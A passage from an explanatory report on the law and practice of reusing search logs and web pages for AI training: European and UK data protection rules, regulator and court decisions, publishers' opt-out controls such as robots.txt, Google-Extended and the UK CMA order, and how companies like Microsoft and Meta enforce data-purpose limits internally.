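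Britain has already changed these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act added a separate article on further processing to the UK GDPR, which lists situations in which a new use automatically counts as compatible. These include fresh consent, research and statistics, and public interests such as detecting crime, but not training a commercial assistant. The Act also defines scientific research to include commercial research that can reasonably be described as scientific, which helps AI laboratories slightly. Statistical results must still be aggregate and not personal. If a company originally relied on consent, the Act makes reuse without new consent harder. A British company therefore still has to assess the five factors for most uses of search logs.

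The European Commission has proposed going further. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published in November 2025, still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. It would amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests override theirs. Companies would have to offer an unconditional right to object. A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's appropriate measures to avoid collecting it. The developer would have to remove any such data it found, unless that took disproportionate effort. The package would also treat reuse for research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose without applying the five factors, and would define research in a way that allows commercial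 aims.

The change on legitimate interests would be modest, since the EDPB already accepts that basis. The exception to Article 9 would matter more because it would remove much of the difficulty with mixed data, at least for companies that filter carefully. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject a separate proposal in the package to narrow the definition of personal data.

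### What regulators and courts have decided about training

Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the company's lead supervisor. On 4 September 2024 the Commission asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models. Eight days later it opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, the Google model that preceded Gemini. The inquiry concerned whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model. Article 35 requires this written analysis of risks before high-risk processing. The issue is narrower than whether the training was lawful, but an assessment would have to describe the data and the purposes of using it. Regulators could therefore learn more about what Google took from Search than outsiders learned from the American trial.

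In April 2025 the Irish regulator also opened an inquiry into the social network X over its use of European users' public posts to train the Grok models. This inquiry directly concerns whether reuse is lawful, because people wrote the posts for a different purpose.

The most detailed court ruling concerns Meta, which planned to start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive way of pursuing it. In weighing the interests, it counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta had announced the plan, and that people could object or make their posts private. Where posts contained sensitive information about third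 parties, the court followed the reasoning of *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing such information takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal.

The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, so its decision carries less weight than a full judgment. A second German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application that August because the matter was no longer urgent. The Cologne ruling is also hard to apply to search logs, because the court relied on the posts being public and search histories are not.

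### Search logs in a ranking model

A search company would say that training a ranking model on its logs isn't reuse, because people type queries to get good results and the model produces them. If the purposes are the same, the compatibility test doesn't apply. Even if a regulator thought the purposes differed slightly, the link between them would be closer than in Digi's case, where the company was repairing a database that customers never saw. Most people would expect a search engine to learn from which links get clicked, and they benefit from it. A ranking model is also less risky than a chatbot because it orders links and doesn't write text that could repeat someone's query.

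Critics have a stronger case against the amount of data than against the purpose. A company needs only counts of clicks to learn that people prefer one boiler repair page to another, so it could delete most individual sessions after a short time. Digi had a valid reason to copy its customers' data but still broke the law by keeping the copy. Critics could also point out that "search" now includes MAGIT, the model that writes the text in AI Overviews.

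The company has the better case on ranking, provided it deletes data on a schedule and can show a regulator that it does. Its case on MAGIT is weaker because a person who searched in 2019 might have expected their clicks to affect the order of search results, but could hardly have expected a model to learn to write from them.

### The same logs in an assistant

The American court found that Google does not use the logs to train the model behind the Gemini app. If it did, Google could argue that the purpose is still to answer people's questions, citing the same court's finding that chatbots grounded in search do a similar job to search engines. The EDPB gives a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. Google could also cite its filters and the off switch. Long, badly phrased questions from real people are also hard to replace.

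However, a person can use Google Search without opening Gemini. In the Facebook case, the Court looked at services separately when people could use them independently, although it was discussing contracts rather than compatibility. Google's 2024 statement to Axios weakens its position, because people who searched at that time could reasonably expect their queries to stay out of its foundation models. Google would also struggle to convince a European regulator that it needed the data, since the American judge found it had decided that pretraining Gemini on search data wasn't worth the cost.

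The objections seem stronger, and they probably rule out reusing searches made before Google gave clear notice. For later searches, Google could plausibly argue that users expected the reuse, but it would still have to satisfy Article 9 and show that it needs the data. Asking for consent would be safer. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, separately requires designated companies to get consent before combining personal data across certain services.

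### Web pages about named people

A man may appear in a newspaper's court report without having a Google account or having written the article. If Google copies the page for its search index and DeepMind then pretrains a model on it, Google is reusing his data, unless it had already specified training as a purpose when it crawled the page.

The Cologne ruling helps the company. The text is public, anyone can find it through a search engine, and the developer wants language and general knowledge, not facts about this man. The developer can't write to everyone whose name appears on the web, or build a general model from text that mentions nobody. Google can add that it honours Google-Extended. The EDPB lists respect for robots.txt among the measures that can reduce the impact of web scraping, so honouring a publisher's refusal can count in the company's favour under data protection law. This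 argument is weaker for the search division's models, which Google-Extended doesn't cover.

The man's argument starts with the Cologne court's reasoning, which relied on people being able to hide their own posts or object in advance. He can't hide the newspaper's article, and Google has no easy way of telling him what it plans. Article 10 of the GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal convictions to cases that the law specifically authorises. The exception for sensitive information that people have "manifestly made public" covers only what they published about themselves.

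A company also can't safely assume that filtering solves the problem. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, an open training set of 12.8 billion captioned images built from web pages. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The dataset's makers had used a tool to blur faces automatically, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more faces. Someone who uploaded a résumé in 2015 to find a job made it public in a sense, but had no reason to expect that it would be used to train an image model. The figures don't carry over to Google's text corpus, which is a different kind of dataset with different filters, but they do show how much personal material can remain after careful cleaning at this scale.

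Under current law, a European court would probably accept pretraining on public pages in general but scrutinise particular categories, such as court reports, leaked documents and pages about children. The developer would need to show that it had excluded the worst sources before training. Even if the company won a general ruling, the man in the court report could still demand that the model not produce his name and conviction.

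### When a trained model is personal data, and what a regulator can order

If a regulator decides that a company had no right to train a model on its search logs, the consequences for the model depend partly on whether it contains personal data.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner took an early position that suited developers, arguing that a large language model doesn't store personal data because training breaks text into fragments and leaves only numerical relationships between them. On this view, people could demand changes to what a chatbot says about them, but not to the model itself.

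The EDPB took a more cautious view in December. It said that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators have to examine each model. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about any person in its training set, or obtain it through queries, by any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. One person with an unusual name and a memorable query could be enough to keep a model from meeting this test. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous.

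The EDPB also distinguishes between models that the public can query and models that only employees can access, so two models trained on the same search logs could have a different legal status. A ranking model that stays on Google's servers and only sorts links might be anonymous, while a model that writes answers for millions of people would need much more testing. The company has to document those tests. If its records don't convince the regulator that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

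Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these principles. They can also temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and the considerations listed by the EDPB include the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy. The regulator may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A regulator would therefore find it easier to order the deletion of a small model fine-tuned on queries than of the base model, which costs far more to replace. Existing techniques for removing particular data from a finished model are imperfect.

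If the model does contain personal data and the same company later uses it, the EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it. If a different company uses the model, it must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, so someone outside the developer has a reason to ask questions. No second company has that duty when Google's search division builds on a model from DeepMind.

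Developers get a better outcome if they can prove that the finished model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, so unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. The regulator could still punish the training, but the company could keep the model. A company without a sound legal basis for using its search logs might therefore find a fine years later acceptable, unless the regulator orders deletion before the company can establish anonymity.

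National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules. In the best-known case of a regulator intervening against a language model, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, citing OpenAI's collection and use of personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the authority had restricted the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model.

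## What website owners can refuse when one crawler serves search and AI

A newspaper can't rely on data protection law to keep its articles out of a model. The uses it can refuse depend on the settings each company offers and, in Britain, on an order from the competition regulator. Almost all of the settings Google offers apply to a copy of the page that it already has.

### One visit, several uses

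Before Googlebot fetches anything from a site, it reads the site's robots.txt file. If the file allows the crawl, Google stores one copy of the page for both search and AI. Google applies a refusal of AI training later, when it filters a training set, so the refusal doesn't stop the visit or the copying. The site's server logs show the same Googlebot visit either way, so the owner can't tell from them whether Google honored the refusal.

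A newspaper that wants readers from search engines but doesn't want to train anyone's AI might publish this file:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Each block starts with a line naming the crawler it applies to, followed by its rules. The asterisk means any crawler without a block of its own, which here includes Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. "Allow: /" allows access to every page, since every path on a site begins with a slash. "Disallow: /drafts/" blocks one folder, and it overrides the "Allow" rule there because the longer, more specific path takes precedence.

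This newspaper uses the Google-Extended block in its robots.txt file to tell Google what it may do with the pages Googlebot collects. There is no separate crawler called Google-Extended. GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot are both OpenAI crawlers. The newspaper blocks GPTBot, which collects training text, and allows OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search. CCBot gathers pages for Common Crawl.

Robots.txt can't stop a crawler that ignores it. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the file in 2023 as a way for sites to signal that they don't want OpenAI and Google to train on their pages, but it also believes that scraping for training is lawful. On that view, a company that ignores the file is being rude but not breaking the law. The file carries more weight in the EU, where the code of practice for general-purpose AI models recognises it as a primary way for publishers to state their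 preferences, as Google's John Mueller pointed out in a post quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026).

The newspaper could also block Googlebot itself. That would keep new articles out of Google's AI, but the newspaper would lose most of its search traffic, so few publishers treat it as a real option.

### What Google-Extended covers

Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, some months after it launched Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about how it would negotiate payment with news publishers. In part of the case, the authority objected that Google had trained the model behind Bard on articles from publishers and news agencies without telling them. It also objected that, until Google-Extended existed, they could not refuse without affecting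 how their articles appeared in Google's other services. Google agreed not to contest the facts, and the authority left open whether the training itself had infringed the publishers' rights.

Google-Extended covers Gemini training and grounding outside Search. Google says in its documentation, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that Google-Extended does not affect whether a site is included in Google Search or how it ranks, and that it is not a way to manage how content appears there. AI Overviews are part of Search, so they can quote a newspaper that has blocked Google-Extended.

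Google-Extended's effect on training the search division's own models has been less clear. Collins told the American court that the opt-out didn't apply to them, but by the summer of 2026 Google was giving a different answer. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, Google's help pages now direct anyone who wants to limit training of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode to Google-Extended. The description of Google-Extended still mentions only Gemini models, the Gemini app and Vertex AI, so a publisher who reads only that would think the opt-out didn't cover the search models.

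A site can't use Google-Extended to refuse training and accept grounding, or the reverse. Google defended this to the CMA by warning of free-riding, in which publishers would get visitors from citations in the Gemini app while refusing the training that makes the app possible. This argument has some merit, though a publisher could answer that it gets visitors in return for the citations and nothing in return for the training. The regulator did not require Google to separate the two. It was concerned that Google benefits from its position in search when it competes in AI, but it saw no evidence that splitting Google-Extended was necessary to address that.

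### Staying in search but out of the answers

The older control over AI Overviews is nosnippet, an instruction in a page's code that stops Google from showing extracts from the page in its results. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google confirms that such controls also apply to AI Overviews. But nosnippet also removes the couple of lines under the link in ordinary results, so a travel magazine that used it would lose that description of its article while its competitors kept theirs. Google doesn't offer nosnippet as a limit on training, so the article could still be used to train a model.

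PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) called this a stark choice, in which publishers could leave the AI features only by giving up visibility in search. Google had considered other options, several of which are compared in exhibit PXR0026, an internal document from the American remedies hearing. The option marked a "hard red line" would have let a publisher stay in Search while refusing to let Google use its pages to ground AI answers there. When the press reported on the document, Google called it an early list of options and not a record of decisions. Even so, Google's controls largely prevented publishers from making that choice for another year.

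On 3 June 2026, the day the UK regulator issued its order, Google announced a new switch in Search Console, its free service for people who run websites. The switch, described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, lets an owner include a site in the AI features of Search or exclude it. An excluded site doesn't appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features of Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles), and Google doesn't use its pages to ground answers in those features. Google says it won't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

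Sites are included by default. A change takes a day or two, sometimes longer while old copies clear from Google's systems. Sections of a site inherit the setting of the whole unless their owner changes it. According to PPC Land, an owner can register one folder, such as the business pages, as a separate property and give it a different setting, although the publication calls the switch a domain-level control. This works for a few sections but would be tedious for a newspaper that wants to withhold forty investigations scattered across its archive.

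Google first offered the switch to some British sites, published detailed instructions later in June, and was extending it worldwide by about the start of September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

Using the switch may not win back many clicks. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%, but a site that excludes itself doesn't remove the overview. If a cycling magazine withholds its review of a bike lock, Google can write about the lock from other reviews, and it warns that what remains may resemble the excluded material. The magazine loses its link in the overview and recovers few of the clicks. The switch is more useful to a publisher whose material nobody else has, or when many publishers use it together.

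The magazine also needs figures to decide. Google launched a report on AI features alongside the switch. It included data on impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates, but not clicks, which a publisher would most want to know about.

### OpenAI's crawlers and Microsoft's tags

OpenAI uses separate crawlers for different purposes. Euronews listed three that a site can block: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user's request calls for them. A newspaper can therefore refuse training by blocking GPTBot without losing its place in ChatGPT's search. It can check its own logs to confirm that GPTBot stays away, but it can't see whether OpenAI trains on the pages that OAI-SearchBot collected for search. For those pages, it relies on OpenAI's word, much as it relies on Google's.

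Microsoft uses Bingbot for both search and AI, and so far it has relied on existing tags to determine what publishers allow. NOARCHIVE originally told search engines not to offer readers a saved copy of a page. In 2023 Microsoft began to treat it as an instruction about Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot. Many newspapers already used the tag to stop people from reading paywalled articles for free through saved copies, and had not stated any preference about chatbots. Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* recommended that they add NOCACHE so that chat users could still find their articles. Under Bing's 2026 guidelines, as Search Engine Journal describes them, NOARCHIVE keeps a page out of Copilot's answers and NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet.

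Microsoft is replacing its existing controls with separate choices for training and grounding, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. A site will also be able to let Microsoft's own AI products ground answers on its pages while blocking the grounding service Microsoft provides to others. None of these choices will affect ordinary Bing rankings. A newspaper could therefore refuse training and still let Copilot cite it, but it can't do the same with the Gemini app.

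Microsoft will start honouring the new preferences on 1 February 2027. On 1 March it will stop treating the old tags as a refusal, and sites that haven't switched by then will lose their opt-out, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). A publisher who added NOARCHIVE in 2023 and leaves the site unchanged will go from refusing Microsoft's AI to permitting it.

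### What the UK order requires

The CMA's order obliges Google to offer its settings for publishers. Most of the order has applied since 3 December 2026, and it runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it. It also protects foreign publishers, but an American newspaper, for example, benefits only for its British readers.

| What Google does with a page | How a site refuses | Position under the UK order |
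|---|---|---|
| Trains models used outside Search, such as the Gemini app's | Google-Extended | In force |
| Grounds answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Google-Extended | In force |
| Trains or fine-tunes the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google-Extended, with a wider scope | In force, but earlier material may stay in the models |
| Grounds answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search Console | In force for sites and folders; single pages from 3 March 2027 |
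| Ranks the page in ordinary results | Only by leaving Google Search | Outside the order |

Training was the hardest part to settle, because some of Google's search models also help with ranking. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning, but only for models used "exclusively" to generate responses in its AI search features. The order omits "exclusively". It covers "the models used to generate responses", which on a plain reading includes a model that also helps with ranking. If Google follows its own wording, a newspaper's refusal would not cover any model that does both jobs, and the newspaper would have no way to tell.

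A rule about output in one country is also hard to apply to training. Google knows roughly where readers are, so it can ground an answer differently for readers in Leeds and Boston. But it can't remove an article's influence from a single model only for readers in the UK. So Google either keeps a separate search model for the UK or applies the refusal everywhere, and the regulator noted that a broader approach could save Google the cost of separate systems. Google-Extended already works worldwide for the Gemini models.

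The order also forbids Google to get around a refusal by obtaining the same pages elsewhere. The CMA's example is knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But Google may take the pages from an open dataset if the dataset's makers obtained them legally. The Financial Times, DMG Media (the publisher of the Daily Mail) and the Guardian's owner were among those who objected that this lets Google ignore their refusals, and several publishers added that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use an open dataset. This answer makes sense if the aim is to stop Google exploiting its search engine, since an open dataset gives it no advantage over a rival, but it doesn't help a publisher who wants to keep its articles out of Gemini.

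A publisher who wants that also has to block the dataset's crawler, CCBot, which is why the newspaper's file lists it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked CCBot, more than blocked GPTBot, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. The IPTC now recommends thirteen different techniques for refusing, which is a lot of work for a local paper with one part-time web editor. Blocking CCBot also doesn't remove articles it has already archived.

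Google is not allowed to penalize a site for refusing. It can't add a ranking signal meant to push such sites down, and it can't strip them of features such as snippets, so publishers no longer have to give up snippets to refuse, as they did with nosnippet. The ban depends on Google's purpose, and the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every "second order" effect on its ranking. If a gardening site refuses training and slips from third place to sixth because Google's relevance model has learned less from pages like its own, that probably isn't a breach. But the site's owner couldn't tell from the drop alone whether Google had lowered the site deliberately.

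Many publishers had asked to be able to refuse training, fine-tuning and grounding separately, since they might want to sell their content for one use and give it away for another. Several wanted to opt out of AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews. The CMA thought these options might also work but were unnecessary and would complicate the controls. It did insist on page-level control. Google had argued that this would require constantly recrawling sites, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of that.

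Google must also explain how it uses crawled pages for training and grounding. It can withhold commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but the CMA has said that a disclosure doesn't count as harmful merely because it might persuade publishers to opt out.

Publishers may not use these rights. Some told the regulator that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they couldn't afford to leave, while others wanted Google to ask for permission first. The order lets Google advertise the benefits of staying in and negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls. By July 2026 Google had struck new deals under which publishers can't opt out of AI indexing, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. Part of the order's purpose was to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and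 those that sell their right to refuse at least get something in return, though small sites are unlikely to get an offer.

### One crawler or two

The BBC, DMG Media, the Guardian's owner and several trade associations wanted a different remedy, crawler separation, in which Google would use one crawler for search and another for generative AI, and sites could block the second. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells bot-management tools, also argued for crawler separation.

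Supporters of a separate AI crawler wanted publishers to be able to see in their own logs how often Google came for AI and which pages it took. Publishers could also use outside tools to block the crawler, or charge it through a marketplace. Several supporters thought separation would also make it easier to monitor what Google does.

Google called requiring separate crawlers for search and AI an extreme structural remedy that would bring consumers no tangible benefit. It would mean crawling much of the web twice, at a cost to Google and to every site serving the extra requests. Microsoft, whose Bingbot does both jobs, also called the requirement disproportionate. DMG Media and the Guardian's owner replied that a second crawler wouldn't materially add to the load on their servers, and others pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA answered that those are far smaller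 than Googlebot, which made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, and that a small cost per site becomes large across all the sites in Google's index.

The regulator rejected the publishers' main claim about trust. Even with a second crawler, Google would still have Googlebot's copy of every page, and somebody would still have to check that the copy didn't pass from search to AI inside the company. That is a good objection, but a second crawler would make the checking simpler. If Google could train only on pages that its AI crawler had fetched, any Googlebot copy in a training set would be a breach. With one crawler, an inspector who finds a copy also has to work out what the site's robots.txt said when Google built the set.

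Google's case against a separate crawler is strongest for grounding. AI Overviews need fresh pages within minutes of a news event, so a second crawler would have to keep up with the first. Pretraining, however, can use pages that are months old. The regulator compared full separation with better settings but didn't consider separating only the pretraining crawl, which would cost less and address the use that publishers find hardest to undo.

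Google's estimates of how difficult these changes would be also deserve some suspicion. According to PPC Land, a senior Google executive said in February 2026 that letting publishers leave AI Overviews was a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing a switch for this less than four months later. Google also argued that a control over fine-tuning could damage its ability to innovate, then told the CMA that it didn't expect to have to build an additional control. The CMA still found the rough size of Google's crawling estimates useful. It concluded that both remedies would be about equally effective and chose the cheaper one.

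### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission may reach a different view. In December 2025 it opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse and still appear in Search. The case also covers videos uploaded to YouTube, and whether Google gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get. In August 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire.

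Google's new switch weakens one part of the complaint, since publishers can now leave the AI features and stay in Search. It doesn't resolve the parts about payment or the period before the switch existed. PPC Land reports that independent publishers also object to the default, arguing that an opt-out gives Google the largest possible pool of content because it includes every publisher that lacks the time or staff to opt out.

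Two respondents to the UK consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, called for mandatory licensing. EU copyright law already lets press publishers refuse the use of their content or ask for a fee, but Davies and Cohen argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined this right. The French fine supports them to some extent, because it punished Google for breaking promises about negotiations under that right. But mandatory licensing would stop publishers from choosing to stay out of AI regardless of the fee, and someone would have to decide what a small site's pages are worth.

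### A shared refusal of training

Publishers have also wanted one instruction that every AI company would follow. Cloudflare tried to supply it with its Content Signals Policy, which adds a new kind of line to robots.txt stating how a company may use pages after collecting them. The company complained in Allen's *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy* that sites otherwise have to choose between staying open to unwanted uses and hiding behind a login. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had told people at Google about the product but Google hadn't said it would comply, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*. He thought ignoring robots.txt might give publishers grounds to sue.

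A newer proposal has wider support. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would follow one shared instruction about training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification and submitted it that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains many of the internet's technical standards. A site would write something like this:

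```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /advertise/
```

The first line names a use instead of a crawler. The second refuses AI training for the whole site, and the third permits it for the folder that holds the newspaper's advertising rates, which the newspaper is happy for chatbots to know. Kelley's draft keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt, which matters because Google's software drops lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Under the draft, a block addressed to every crawler with an asterisk doesn't count as a refusal, so even a site that blocks all crawlers will have to add the new lines to state a preference about training.

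None of the companies were following the instruction when they announced their support for it. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google intends to begin in early 2027. OpenAI said it would begin in the coming months, and Anthropic said it had started the work but gave no date. Abu-Fadel (2026) stressed in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers will depend on each company's choice to honour the instruction, because the draft isn't yet a standard and compliance is voluntary.

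The instruction covers only training because the IETF's working group on AI preferences has found it harder to agree on other uses. Open Future (2026) described a dispute over whether the group's vocabulary should have a category for the use of pages when a model answers a question. Some participants said this was the use publishers wanted to control and where future business would lie. The two sides couldn't agree, and the editors kept a broad category called "ai-use" in the draft. The group was still revising the vocabulary in September 2026, when Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*.

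Google plans to treat the shared instruction refusing "ai-training" as a block on Google-Extended, so a newspaper that uses it will also disappear from the grounded answers of the Gemini app. The newspaper can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also permits Gemini training. The UK regulator has said that if an industry standard emerges, it will consider whether its own page-level rule is still appropriate, and Google has told it that the two should not diverge. This draft standard wouldn't replace that rule, which covers grounding inside Search.

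## How a company separates data by purpose in its own systems

When someone refuses to let a search company train AI on their data, the company has to stop its AI training team's program from reading a file that another team's program reads all day.

### Who may open a file, and what for

Most companies protect data with access control, a list of the people and programs that may open each file. This works well for keeping sales staff out of the payroll, but it doesn't limit what people on the list use the data for. For example, an engineer who repairs search ranking needs the click logs, and can still open them if a manager later asks for a chatbot's training set. The engineer can also copy the useful columns into a new table with its own, perhaps longer, access list. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), access control governs permissions and stored data but not data in use.

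A company that stores the data for each purpose separately can use access lists to limit what the data is used for. Meta did this for years and also relied on "point checks", lines of code that test whether a use is allowed before a program continues. Meta (2024) explained that neither method worked well once its rules applied across dozens of systems. Shared code often processes data for several purposes, and engineers had to keep re-auditing individual files and programs to confirm that the checks still worked.

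*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) distinguishes software that controls where data goes from software that controls why somebody uses it. If a company forbids search logs to leave the search division, the AI laboratory can't receive them, but the search division can still train its own text-writing model on them, as Google's did. A rule that allows the logs only for ranking would prevent that training, but the company needs both rules because a ranking job could still write its output to a folder that everyone reads.

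### The working parts

The company first needs an inventory of its data. Meta (2025) lists tables, logs and AI models among the things it has to catalogue. A large company has millions of these, and some are hard to identify. For example, a column of search queries may be named "q2" by an engineer who has since left without telling anyone what it holds.

Purpose labels specify what the company may do with each item of data. The company has to decide how much data one label covers. *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, a Google white paper by Novak, Deutscher and colleagues from September 2025, gives the example of a file in which a single record contains a location. If labels apply to whole files, the company has to treat everything in that file as location data. Labelling each row avoids this but takes more storage and more checks. The paper considers labels on whole datasets sufficient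 for pretraining, where a few researchers work with a few very large datasets. It favours labels on rows for fine-tuning, where many researchers mix examples from different places. A single label works for a web crawl only after someone has removed the sites that refused that use.

A person labelling data knows why a file exists but may type "ZIP4" instead of "ZIP+4", and a program that looks for the exact label will then miss it. Software can scan everything but has to guess at meaning. A Google paper favours having software suggest a label and a person approve it, preferably while an engineer is still writing the code that collects the data.

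Data lineage is the record of which datasets and models came from which others. Software can build much of it by tracking which files programs read and write. In shared systems this produces too many connections, because a program that reads two hundred tables seems to link them all. People therefore have to add what each job was for. Meta's lineage graph has billions of links across its AI, data warehouse and web systems, according to *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026).

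Finally, enforcement software compares a job's purpose with the labels on its inputs and blocks the job if they don't match. Because pretraining is so expensive, a Google paper calls for checking for forbidden datasets when engineers configure a training job, before it starts.

### Bing's automated audit

The first well-documented system of this kind at a search engine ran on Bing's data pipeline. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes how Microsoft had previously checked by hand whether it kept its privacy promises. Lawyers wrote the policy, "privacy champions" in the product teams interpreted it, and auditors periodically asked developers whether they had followed it. Finding the right people for a single step could take weeks.

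The researchers built two tools. LEGALEASE is a small language in which a policy writer states rules as prohibitions with exceptions. A rule against training an assistant on search queries might look like this:

```
DENY DataType SearchQuery
     UseForPurpose AssistantTraining
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType SearchQuery:OptIn
```

The first two lines forbid the use, and the last allows it for queries from people who have agreed. The ending ":OptIn" describes the state of the data, and other endings can mark it as encrypted, truncated or past its deletion date. Twelve of Microsoft's privacy champions, most of them with little coding experience, read a one-page guide and translated nine policy clauses into LEGALEASE. They averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness.

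GROK, the other tool, built the inventory and the lineage. It read the logs of Bing's data-processing system, worked out which program had used which column, and attached labels. At first it labelled columns by their names, so a column with "email" in its name was labelled as probably holding email addresses. This was wrong often enough that the team wrote about 2,500 exceptions. For example, "emailResponseRate" held a number, and "entityEmail" held the email addresses of businesses that Bing had found on public web pages. GROK then copied each label along the lineage to everything computed from the labelled column.

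The five-person team's system covered 77,000 jobs and 1.1 million lines of code on an average day, and about a fifth of that code had changed since the day before. Building the daily graph took 20 minutes, and checking it against the whole policy took another 10. The researchers chose the most connected pieces of code and asked 12 development teams to confirm about 18 labels each. Together, these confirmations and the automatic analysis gave accurate labels to 60% of the graph.

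The other 40% is the obvious weakness. Without a reliable list of the true labels, the researchers couldn't say how many violations GROK missed. They also gave only weak guarantees against a developer who deliberately mislabelled data or chose misleading names. GROK was an automated audit that gave people a ranked list of suspicious jobs to investigate, but it didn't stop any of those jobs. The rules the team tested were mostly about advertising, storage and sharing, because the work dates from 2014, before chatbots were a common concern.

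### Facebook's memo

Facebook's engineers were in a worse position in 2021. In an internal memo that year, which Vice published in April 2022, privacy engineers in the company's advertising and business products group told managers that it lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", as quoted in ACS's *Facebook has lost control of your data*. Facebook therefore couldn't confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", which regulators expected.

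*Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reports that Facebook engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink flows everywhere, and nobody can put it back in the bottle or confine it to the permitted parts of the lake. The engineers blamed "open borders" between the company's systems and a similarly open culture.

IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data* reported Facebook's reply that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the memo that it couldn't comply with privacy rules. That is fair up to a point. The memo doesn't document a particular violation, and the engineers wanted money to fix the problem, which gave them some reason to describe it vividly. But they were admitting the problem to their own managers, which makes the memo better evidence than a public statement about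 privacy would be. A company with this problem may believe its promise about training data and still be unable to check whether it has kept it.

### Meta's Policy Zones

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since published a good deal about its solution, Policy Zones, which is meant to block forbidden uses of data as they happen. Its principle is that data derived from a restricted source must carry restrictions at least as strict as the source's. To explain this, Meta (2025) used the example of data about messages, such as delivery times, which it uses to catch spam.

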